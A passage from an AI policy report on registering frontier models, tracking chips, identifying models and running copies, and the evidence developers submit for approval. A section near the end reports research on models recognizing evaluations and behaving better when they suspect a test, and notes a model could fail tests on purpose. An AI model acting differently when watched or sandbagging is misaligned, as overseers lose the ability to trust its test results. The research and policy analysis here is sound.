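Larkspur would have to file before giving the public access to L-3. The authors considered an earlier deadline, since American drug companies register a new drug before clinical trials and pesticide makers register before manufacturing. They rejected this because a developer can't report test results or total computation partway through training, and because many experimental models never leave the company. Larkspur could finish training in November, file on February 28 and launch on March 1 without waiting for a decision. But officials would know nothing about L-3 for three months, and would never learn of it if Larkspur only used it internally.

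The main entries would look like this:

| Field | Larkspur's entry | Limits on what it must report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, tax number, address, emergency contact | Must be a legal entity |
| Model | L-3 family, first version, launch on March 1 | A unique name for each version |
| Openness | Weights, data and code all withheld | Must list any part it shares |
| Size | 1 trillion parameters, all active | Total accurate to within 10 percent |
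| Computation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning | Accurate to within 10 percent |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens of text | Accurate to within 5 percent; no sources |
| Design | Transformer (the usual design for language models), with number and types of layers | Not enough detail to copy it |
| Hardware | 10²⁰ operations a second, rented; cloud company named | No locations |
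| Security | How it protects the weights, data and code | Description only |
| Evaluations | Results of the tests it ran | No particular test required |
| Uses | Writes text and computer code for businesses | A few plain sentences |
| Monitoring | What it tracks after launch and what triggers a response | Its own practices |

McKernon and colleagues left data center locations out of the register because thieves and saboteurs could use a leaked list. They also left out the sources of training data because developers would oppose the whole register to keep those sources secret.

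The entry on evaluations is probably the weakest. Larkspur must share the results of its tests but doesn't have to run any, so a developer that tests thoroughly has more embarrassing results to report than one that hardly tests. Requiring each developer to list the dangers it did not test for would reduce this problem.

The margins of error also cause trouble near the registration threshold. A developer that had used 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could report 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is within 10 percent of the true figure but below the threshold. The margins should apply only to the figures in an entry, not to whether a developer must file one.

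### Updates, access and penalties

Developers release many versions of a model, and a full entry for each would overwhelm the authority with paperwork, so the proposal lets developers group versions into families. Larkspur would file a new full entry only when a version exceeded the family's most capable member by about 20 percent in size, computation or data, or when its dangerous abilities were significantly greater. Otherwise it would report only the new version's name. A version released more than two years after the first registration would need a new family.

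Read literally, the 20 percent rule lets a model grow in small steps. Larkspur could release versions trained with 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, each less than 20 percent above the one before. The last would have used 58 percent more training operations than the only version Larkspur had described in full. Measuring growth from the last full entry would prevent this. Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which would probably reveal the larger figure within months.

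Only approved government staff could read the full entries. The public could search for a model's name and learn whether its developer had registered it.

If Larkspur didn't file, it could face a daily fine or one set as a percentage of its annual turnover. But enforcement would depend mainly on Larkspur's customers. A phone maker that wanted to build L-3 into its products would have to check the register first, and could be fined for using a model that should have been registered but wasn't. Banks already have a similar duty to verify their customers' identities. Because Larkspur would lose sales if it didn't register, even a government with few inspectors could put pressure on it.

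However, a customer can't easily tell whether a model missing from the registry was large enough to need registering. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee this in their contracts. That should work for companies that buy access to L-3, but someone who downloads weights from an anonymous account has no seller to ask for a guarantee.

### Notification and the public database in Europe

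The EU's AI Act has separate arrangements for general-purpose models and for products with a sensitive use.

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or after it becomes known that it will. With 100,000 chips, Larkspur would pass this threshold on the third day of training, and it would know that before it started because it had booked the chips in advance. If it planned to sell L-3 in Europe, the Commission should therefore learn about the model months earlier than an authority running the register that McKernon and colleagues propose.

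The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, and the developer can use it to argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

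The second arrangement is a database of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. A company must register such a system before selling it, separately from the conformity assessment that checks it against the Act's requirements. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as primarily a contact directory. Most of it is open to the public, but entries on policing and migration go into a restricted section. L-3 would not appear in the database just for being a powerful model, but if another company turned it into a recruiting tool, that company would have to register the tool.

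A company can decide that its product is not high-risk despite being used in a sensitive field, for example because the product only does preparatory work. The original Act requires the company to register that decision too. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, proposed deleting this requirement. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save businesses and governments between €297 million and €433 million.

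The drawback of this saving is that if a company wrongly exempts its own product and leaves no record, officials can learn of the mistake only from a complaint, an inspection or an accident. The European Parliament and the Council could change the Commission's proposed amendments before adopting them, so the deletion may not be part of current law. The Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were ready. None of the main measures it listed would change the notification duty for the largest models.

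### China's filings

In China, the duty to file depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on computation. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules from the law firm Han Kun, traces the system to March 2022. Since then, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway opinion or mobilize people have had to file those algorithms and carry out a security assessment. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended filing to synthetic text, voices and images, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them.

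An algorithm filing includes the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment, according to McKernon and colleagues. The provider submits it within ten working days of starting the service, so it is a registration in the ordinary sense.

The filing for generative AI, under the interim measures of August 2023, is more demanding. A company that offers its own model to the public must complete a national filing. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration with the local regulator. This resembles ControlAI's separate licenses for developers and applications, except that applications rely mostly on the model's filing. Applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a customer can look for it on the regulator's published list.

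The list is growing quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, more than half of them that year, and local regulators had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February. A later Digital Policy Alert notice adds 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 and 530. In July the regulator announced seven more filings, for AI services that run on phones, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

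The length of the filing process is the best sign that officials do more than record filings. Recording a name and an address would take a few minutes, but in February 2026 Beijing's authorities said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing is a useful example because it accounts for about 30 percent of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

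As a form of approval, the generative AI filing is less open than a well-run licensing system because the regulator lists only completed filings. Outsiders can't tell how many companies are still waiting or have given up, or why. Enforcement is also hard to judge. Merits & Tree reports that regulators acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, but that total doesn't show how many lacked a filing.

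### What three American states require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws in California, New York and Illinois follow the same core template. New York and Illinois now share California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a "large" developer. The law firm Davis Polk confirms the New York thresholds.

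New York adopted them in an amendment that its governor signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definition of a frontier model no longer contains the test of computing costs or the clause on distilled models discussed in the previous section.

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also pay its share of the cost of running the system. The ban takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, contains a nearly identical ban that starts on the same day.

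This comes closer to a license than anything else in the three laws, since operating without the paperwork is illegal. But it is still registration, because neither statute gives officials an express power to reject a complete statement on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous. It is unclear what counts as complete. Under both statutes, the statement must contain all the information the responsible office requires, so an office could delay a developer by repeatedly asking for more, without formally refusing it.

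The statutes themselves list little information for developers to file. If Larkspur had revenue of $800 million and an office in Manhattan, it would give New York its business names and addresses and three contacts. As a private company, it would also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. It would not have to describe or name L-3, so the result is a register of developers. Larkspur would renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model changed hands or the information changed materially.

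If Larkspur ignored the duty, either state could, after notice and a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day and collect the unpaid fees. Fines for a full year would total $365,000, about 0.05 percent of its revenue. The attorney general could also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company that can afford a frontier model, but few such companies would want to tell customers and investors that they were operating illegally.

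The laws require large developers to send other documents to the government as well:

| Filing | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of identity and owners | None | Every two years, from 2027 | Every year, from 2027 |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
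| Independent audit report | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |

The deadlines for reporting incidents shorten to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California otherwise gives developers much longer than the other two states do. A developer can agree on a different schedule for the summaries on internal use, which cover models the company runs but has not released. The model registry proposed in 2024 would not include those models.

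Developers publish their safety frameworks, and a report on each new model, on their own websites. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the developers that have filed statements, but they exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Each state will instead publish an annual report with anonymized totals, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

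The revenue test keeps well-funded laboratories with few customers off these lists, but they must still publish a short report on each frontier model and report serious incidents.

### Whether registration is worth the trouble

The best argument for a register is that it gives officials useful information with little effort from developers. Larkspur already knows how much computation it used and who owns the company. If L-3 causes harm, officials know whom to call and whom to sue. Before legislators write a rule for models with certain abilities, they can find out which companies it would affect.

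*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi (2026) with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, explains why this information matters. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's law tries to ease this problem by making companies disclose evidence about risks, but Ziosi adds that governments must be able to verify what companies tell them. The argument should also appeal to people who doubt the dangers, because several years of register entries without serious incidents would support their case against licensing.

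How much officials learn depends on the form. New York's disclosure statement would show them who owns Larkspur, but not whether L-3 can hack into a bank. They would learn far more from McKernon and colleagues' form, but it would take more work to complete and do more damage if it leaked.

Entries can go out of date between updates. If Larkspur updates its entry in January and weakens its safeguards in February, officials might not know until July. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would burden developers without revealing much more. A better solution is to require an update within days of changes such as publishing the weights or loosening security, and to leave routine details for the twice-yearly check.

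Deciding how much of the registry to make public is harder. If outside researchers can't read the entries, they can't spot a false one, and the public has to trust officials who may have missed it. If the entries are public, a criminal could learn which models are good at hacking and how companies guard them. Keeping the entries confidential doesn't fully remove this danger, because government data can be stolen. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a model's name, developer, size and the kinds of tests done on it, while keeping detailed results and security measures private.

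Some opponents fear that registration is a first step toward licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that they want a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing among the things a register would make possible, along with limits on who may use powerful models, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Opponents are therefore right that a register would make licensing easier to introduce, though a legislature would normally still have to vote for it. McKernon and colleagues reply that a register would also let officials deal with small problems before these led to calls for harsher rules.

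China is the best evidence for the critics, because a filing there became an approval while still being called a filing. New York and Illinois have made that change somewhat easier to repeat by banning unregistered developers and letting officials decide what the statement must contain. A legislature that wanted only a register could specify that a filing takes effect on receipt, and that officials may fine a developer for an incomplete entry but not stop it from operating.

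The remaining objection is that a register is useless if nobody competent reads it. McKernon and colleagues accept that officials would find it hard to check a description of a model's design, and would need a team of specialists to verify security. They want the government to run the register itself so that staff who handle the entries gradually learn the subject. New York and Illinois plan to fund the responsible offices by charging large developers for the cost. The European Commission estimated that the extra oversight work in its simplification package would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, and that it could move only 15 of them from other jobs. That work goes well beyond keeping a register, but it gives some idea of what reading the entries properly might involve. An office with two or three employees could manage a list of owners and telephone numbers, and probably should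 not ask developers for much more until it has staff who can use the information.

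## Serial numbers for chips, models and running copies

Once Larkspur has registered L-3, officials know the model exists. They still can't tell whether the file on a particular server is L-3, or which chips were used to train it. For that they need a unique identifier, meaning a serial number or code that distinguishes one chip, model version or running copy from every other.

A serial number is of little use unless someone keeps a register that ties it to an owner and a place, and owners report when they sell or move the object. Inspectors also have to check the objects against the register from time to time, or an owner could sell a chip without reporting it and not be caught.

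The systems for tracking medical devices and guns have gaps. American medical devices carry a unique identifier, and the Food and Drug Administration keeps a database that McKernon and colleagues describe as meant to track devices precisely throughout their lifecycle. But the database lists device models, not individual units. To find patients with pacemakers from a faulty batch, officials need hospitals to have scanned and kept the part of the identifier that gives the batch, and many hospitals have been slow to do this.

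The United States has no central register of gun owners. To trace a gun, federal officials take its serial number to the manufacturer, then to the wholesaler, then to the shop whose sales form names the first buyer. About three in four traces from 2017 to 2021 reached a buyer, according to the federal firearms bureau. In most states, later private sales don't have to be recorded, so that buyer may have sold the gun years before the crime. A register of chips would have the same weakness unless every resale was recorded.

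### From the chip factory to the buyer

Anyone can print a false label on a chip's package, so a register needs a number inside the chip. Modern processors very probably have one already. The blogger nacicankaya describes the usual method in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. Before packaging, the factory blows a pattern of microscopic fuses that encodes the production batch, the silicon wafer and the chip's position on it. An inspector can read the code through test pins on the circuit board. A smuggler could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but blown fuses can't be restored, so choosing a new number would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit.

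TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, has not confirmed that it keeps a full list of these numbers, though it very likely does. An employee working with smugglers could delete entries from such a list. To expose such tampering, nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish a *cryptographic hash* of the list, a short code computed from all of its entries. If anyone later changed the list, its hash would no longer match the published one. Outsiders could not work out the chip numbers from the published hash.

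*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using such serial numbers in an international directory of chip owners. At the time, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with fine enough circuitry, so inspectors could count the chips there and record each handover until a chip reached its final owner. The directory would miss many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, some of which governments can't locate.

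Most legislation starts at the sale instead. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a bill from five U.S. senators, lapsed when that Congress ended. It would have required chip sellers and cloud companies to check their foreign customers and report suspicious transactions. They would have had to record each customer's name, true owners and internet address, and where the customer would use the product. Owners of data centers capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, the size of the one Larkspur rents, would have had to report the centers' locations.

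The bill did not require anyone to record serial numbers, and its customer checks did not apply to American buyers, which included any company organized under American law. A smuggler could therefore have set up a company in Delaware, bought the chips through it and shipped them abroad. According to nacicankaya, a network that American authorities broke up in December 2025 had used shell companies and false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted chips still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asia.

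### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a register lists 100,000 chips and that owners have secretly passed on 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. An inspector picks a number at random and asks the owner to produce that chip. The chance that the chip is there is 0.99, and the chance that n chips in a row are all there is about 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need

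0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Inspectors must therefore check 299 chips, or 298 if they never pick the same one twice. A register of a million chips would need about the same number, because the number depends on the share of chips missing. Smaller diversions are much harder to find. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,950, and if only 10 were missing, about 26,000.

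The calculation assumes that inspectors choose from the whole register and that owners have no time to bring back a missing chip. The 299 chips could be in dozens of countries. Checking 299 chips in one building would be far cheaper, but inspectors would find nothing if the missing chips belonged to someone else. Choosing from the register would also miss any chip that was never registered. Some missing chips will have been broken and thrown away, so a missing chip is only a reason to investigate.

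Shavit wants inspectors to look for forbidden training runs as well as missing chips. Software built into each chip would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and store a hash of that copy. The owner would keep detailed records of every training run. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, look for tampering, read the stored hashes and check that the owner's records account for them.

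For a run that lasts as long as the period between inspections, the number of chips to sample is

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, f is the average number of copies each chip saves per day and T is the length of the period in days. If each chip saves one copy every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, a chip that took part has a 95 percent chance of holding evidence. If 1 percent of the chips took part, inspectors would need to sample 314 of the owner's chips for a 95 percent chance of catching the run, slightly more than in the simpler case.

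Large runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. By Shavit's figures, an owner of 100,000 chips would need about 60 chip inspections a year to give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching a run slightly larger than L-3's. The same chance would require 771 inspections for a run of about 10²⁵ operations, and about 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

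The staffing is therefore affordable, but Shavit left some technical problems open. Owners might forge training records, and researchers had no proven way to detect this efficiently. The chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and the software can't easily distinguish the jobs it should record from the rest.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors could visit fewer sites if chips could show roughly where they were. In the leading method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and could not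 pass for a local one. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges this method harder to fool than GPS but much less precise. It can show which region a chip is in, but not which building. A thief who extracted the secret key could use a machine in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. A chip that never replies may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or its owner may have switched it off.

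*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends timed messages backed by physical inspections. It concludes that the system would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that its advocates have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. CSET also wants to make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. This would deal with the resale problem that hampers gun tracing.

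Even an accurate location may not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A developer can also rent permitted chips over the internet without moving them. A licensing authority needs to know who is using the chips and for what, so cloud companies' customer records would be more useful to it than location data.

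### The Chip Security Act

In December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had diverted them.

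The department could choose among several mechanisms, including location messages and "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can prepare. The objection is correct, and the sampling calculation above would fail for the same reason, but the department could fix this in its own rules by requiring short notice and random selection.

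The industry has disputed whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but it does sell a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

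Lawmakers then attached the measure to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The text that a senior House Republican released on December 8 would place new chip-tracking requirements on businesses, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted when the article was published. A former White House official cited in the article said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which might close part of the rental gap.

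The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031. At about $200,000 a year per official, that would pay for roughly a dozen people, so companies would have to do most of the checking. The committee's version covers only chips that go abroad or change hands there. If the final law does the same, officials will have no register of the chips that an American developer might use in Texas or Virginia to train a model without a permit.

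### Identifying a model by its weights

A developer can identify a model by computing a hash of its weights. SHA-256, a common method, produces a string of 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same string, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

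L-3 has a trillion parameters. If each takes two bytes, the weights fill two terabytes, and an ordinary computer could hash them in under an hour. Officials could test L-3, record its hash in their decision and later check that Larkspur was running exactly the file they had tested. Larkspur could publish the hash without revealing the weights. The settings, filters and outside tools that Larkspur adds to L-3 can also change its behavior, so officials would need to record those too.

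This sensitivity helps anyone who wants to disguise a model. If a thief changed one of L-3's trillion numbers by a tiny amount, the model would behave as before, but its hash would match nothing on the register. Innocent changes, such as rounding the weights so that the model costs less to run, also change the hash. A hash can therefore prove that two files are the same, but not that two models are meaningfully different.

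Other ways of identifying a model tolerate small changes better:

| Method | What it identifies | After a small change to the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Whatever the developer calls L-3.1 | Stays the same unless the developer changes it | The developer can alter the model under the same number |
| Hash | One exact set of files | Becomes completely different | It can't connect an altered copy to the original |
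| Watermark (a hidden pattern in the weights or output) | Models or text that carry the pattern | Often survives | Further training, or rewording the output, can remove it |
| Lineage record | The parent model and what someone did to it | Needs a new entry | It depends on people declaring their changes |

Lineage records suit fine-tuned models best. If a hospital software company adapted L-3, it would record L-3's hash, the hash of its own version and a description of the training it did in between. If L-3 later turned out to have a dangerous flaw, officials could find every declared descendant.

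A person who has removed a model's safeguards is unlikely to declare the change. Investigators who have both the original and modified files can often match them by comparing the weights, because light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. This doesn't work for a model distilled from the original, because the new model has its own weights.

### Identifying a running copy

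A company can run one set of weights as thousands of copies at once. Each copy may start in seconds and disappear when its task is done. The copies all have the same hash, and the filing number that Chinese applications must display doesn't distinguish them either, because every copy of a service shares it.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single conversation, an identifier so that people and businesses dealing with it could look up information about it. The researchers thought identifiers were most justified for systems that can have large effects, for instance by moving money or contacting real people. These include many AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

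Suppose a copy of L-3 contacts a bank for one of Larkspur's customers. It could present a digital certificate that lists Larkspur, the model version, a code for the customer, the actions the customer has allowed and an expiry time. The bank would check Larkspur's digital signature before answering. If the copy began guessing passwords, the bank could send the identifier to Larkspur, which could stop that copy and find out who had started it.

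Standards bodies have begun to work on this. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a paper on identity for AI agents. It found that existing methods work fairly well for agents inside one company, but less well when agents deal with other organizations or hand tasks to other agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project to adapt existing identity standards to help organizations control what agents can access. The project does not require any agent to carry an identifier.

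Someone who runs downloaded weights at home has no reason to issue an honest certificate. A bank could refuse agents without one, but an agent might still use the bank's website by posing as a person. Identifiers are therefore likely to work well when an agent's operator wants access to a service, and poorly when the operator wants to hide.

### Why officials can track chips better than software

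Of the three, only chips are suited to tracking by serial number. A few factories make them, so officials can learn how many exist. An owner who sells a chip no longer has it, so an inspector can notice that it is gone.

Copying a model leaves no such gap. If a thief copied L-3, even an inspector who visited every registered holder would find every file in place with the correct hash. Shavit accepts that once someone has trained a model illegally, others can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. At two terabytes, L-3 would fill the memory of about 84 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Rounding its weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to 21 cards, which a small criminal group could obtain.

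Officials can identify a model they already have, and they can track a running copy if its operator cooperates. This is enough to confirm that a permit holder is running the version they tested. To find unlicensed models, they will have to rely mainly on chip tracking, cloud customers' records and tips.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A chip register would show how much computing power each company had, and if it leaked, saboteurs could learn where the chips were. Privacy advocates worry that tracking features would become government surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that location data would stay with the companies, which would notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

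That reply is reasonable on privacy, but a company that reports on its own customers may lose sales. Because of such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the location servers. An independent operator would be a better compromise than either the seller or the government, provided it collected only a rough location and could not see what the chips were computing.

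Developers' secrets are somewhat easier to protect. In Shavit's plan, a developer would first hand over only hashes of its training records. Inspectors would later check the actual records inside a computer cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, so the data would not leave it. Shavit would also exempt personal computers, arguing that policing them would be unacceptable. Small training runs, and copies of stolen models on gaming cards, would therefore go unmonitored.

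Agent identifiers affect personal privacy most directly, since a permanent number tied to a named customer would let banks, shops and websites combine their records of what that person had asked an agent to do. Larkspur could avoid this by giving each task a new number and disclosing the customer's name only under a court order. A bank could still use the number to report a misbehaving agent, but not to recognize the same customer on a later task.

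## The evidence an applicant submits and who certifies it

A hash lets officials confirm which model they are looking at, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Most of the evidence about its risks has to come from the developer, which has the model, the test records and many of the people who can interpret them. A permit law therefore has to specify what the developer must submit and who certifies that it is true and sufficient.

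### What Larkspur would file

No American law has settled the list. Judging by the main proposals and by what large developers already publish, Larkspur's application to release L-3 would contain four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What Larkspur would file | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | L-3's results on hacking exercises and biology questions, and trials that compare people who use L-3 with people who don't | That L-3 can do something dangerous |
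| Safeguard tests | Records of attempts to get around L-3's refusals and filters | That certain attacks fail |
| Security measures | Who can reach the weights, and how far hired hackers got in a staged break-in | How skilled a thief would have to be |
| Safety argument | A document explaining why the other evidence adds up to an acceptable risk | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on |

A capability test is most informative when the model succeeds. If L-3 breaks into a practice network, it has the skill. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a customer might later get it to succeed.

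Testers can also get different scores from the same test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. When Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, ran it on the released version in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have allowed more computation or used a different selection of problems. Both figures may have been accurate, but if they had measured a dangerous skill with a legal limit of 20 percent, the model would have passed in Epoch's test and failed in OpenAI's. A legal standard therefore has to specify the version of the model, its tools and the computation it may use.

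Safeguard tests can miss a low rate of successful attacks. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get instructions for a nerve agent out of L-3, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be 0.3 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 attempts would fail (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If customers then made 100,000 such attempts, about 300 could succeed. Attackers also learn from one another, so a single method that works can spread quickly.

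Evidence about security goes out of date fastest. A staged break-in in January shows only how well Larkspur guarded the weights that month. Larkspur also has good reason to leave details of its defenses out of its application, because a thief could use them. Officials may therefore have to inspect the defenses on site.

The safety argument connects the other evidence to a conclusion about safety. Larkspur might argue that L-3 can't help a beginner make a pathogen. Or it might argue that even if L-3 could, its filters would block the attempt and nobody can steal an unfiltered copy. Officials can then see which claims the conclusion depends on. But the people writing the argument may assume its conclusion from the start. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety argument of this kind when one crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review in 2009 found that the argument was full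 of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

### Models that recognize a test

Capability and safeguard tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way for testers as it will for customers. By 2025 researchers had good reason to doubt that it does. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly identify the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

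A model's ability to recognize a test matters most if the model then behaves better than usual. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing group, reported that training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules cut the rate of such behavior in o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test. The researchers found that this belief by itself reduced misconduct, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned that it might be in a test, in about 13 percent of one set of transcripts. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

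A model's ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill even if it recognized that the network wasn't real, though a model could also hide a skill by failing on purpose. Officials could require applicants to report how often a model's output mentioned being tested, and to include tests built from real customer sessions. They still couldn't rule out a model that recognizes tests without mentioning it.

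### "Certified Safe", from plan to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval system for frontier models, based on how American aviation officials certify a new type of aircraft. The developer and the regulator would agree on the tests before anyone has the results, which would prevent many arguments over evidence.

Once Larkspur planned to train L-3 with more computation than a set threshold, it would need a *training authorization* before starting. In its application, Larkspur would describe the model, give a timetable and estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training. The regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures.

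Training would then go ahead under monitoring. Meanwhile the regulator would draw up a list of requirements for release, called the *certification basis*, and Larkspur would plan experiments to show that L-3 met each one. One requirement might be that hired chemists try for 2,000 hours to get a nerve agent recipe from L-3 and fail. The two sides would agree on who counts as a chemist and what counts as a recipe before either knew how L-3 would perform. They could also test saved versions of the model during training. If L-3 proved much more capable than Larkspur had forecast, the regulator would have reason to trust the forecast less.

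After training, Larkspur would have to show that L-3 met each requirement, and the regulator would check the experiments against the list. If L-3 passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions for legal use, and instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

This procedure makes it harder for an applicant to misreport its results. Larkspur couldn't quietly replace a failed experiment with an easier one, because the plan would already be on file. *Certified Safe* also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a team deleted a bad result. An official who only reads Larkspur's report may catch inconsistencies, but rerunning a few experiments on L-3 could expose invented results.

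The plan has other weak points, and *Certified Safe* lists several of them. A developer could use an unapproved model inside the company. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements, or how to design reliable experiments for all of them. Because Larkspur would help plan its own examination, it could steer the regulator toward experiments it expected to pass.

### The question S. 5616 would have asked

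*Certified Safe* leaves most of the requirements to negotiation. S. 5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, would have set the central test by statute. The test was how much a model added to a *baseline risk*, meaning the harm a person could already threaten without help from any covered frontier model. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

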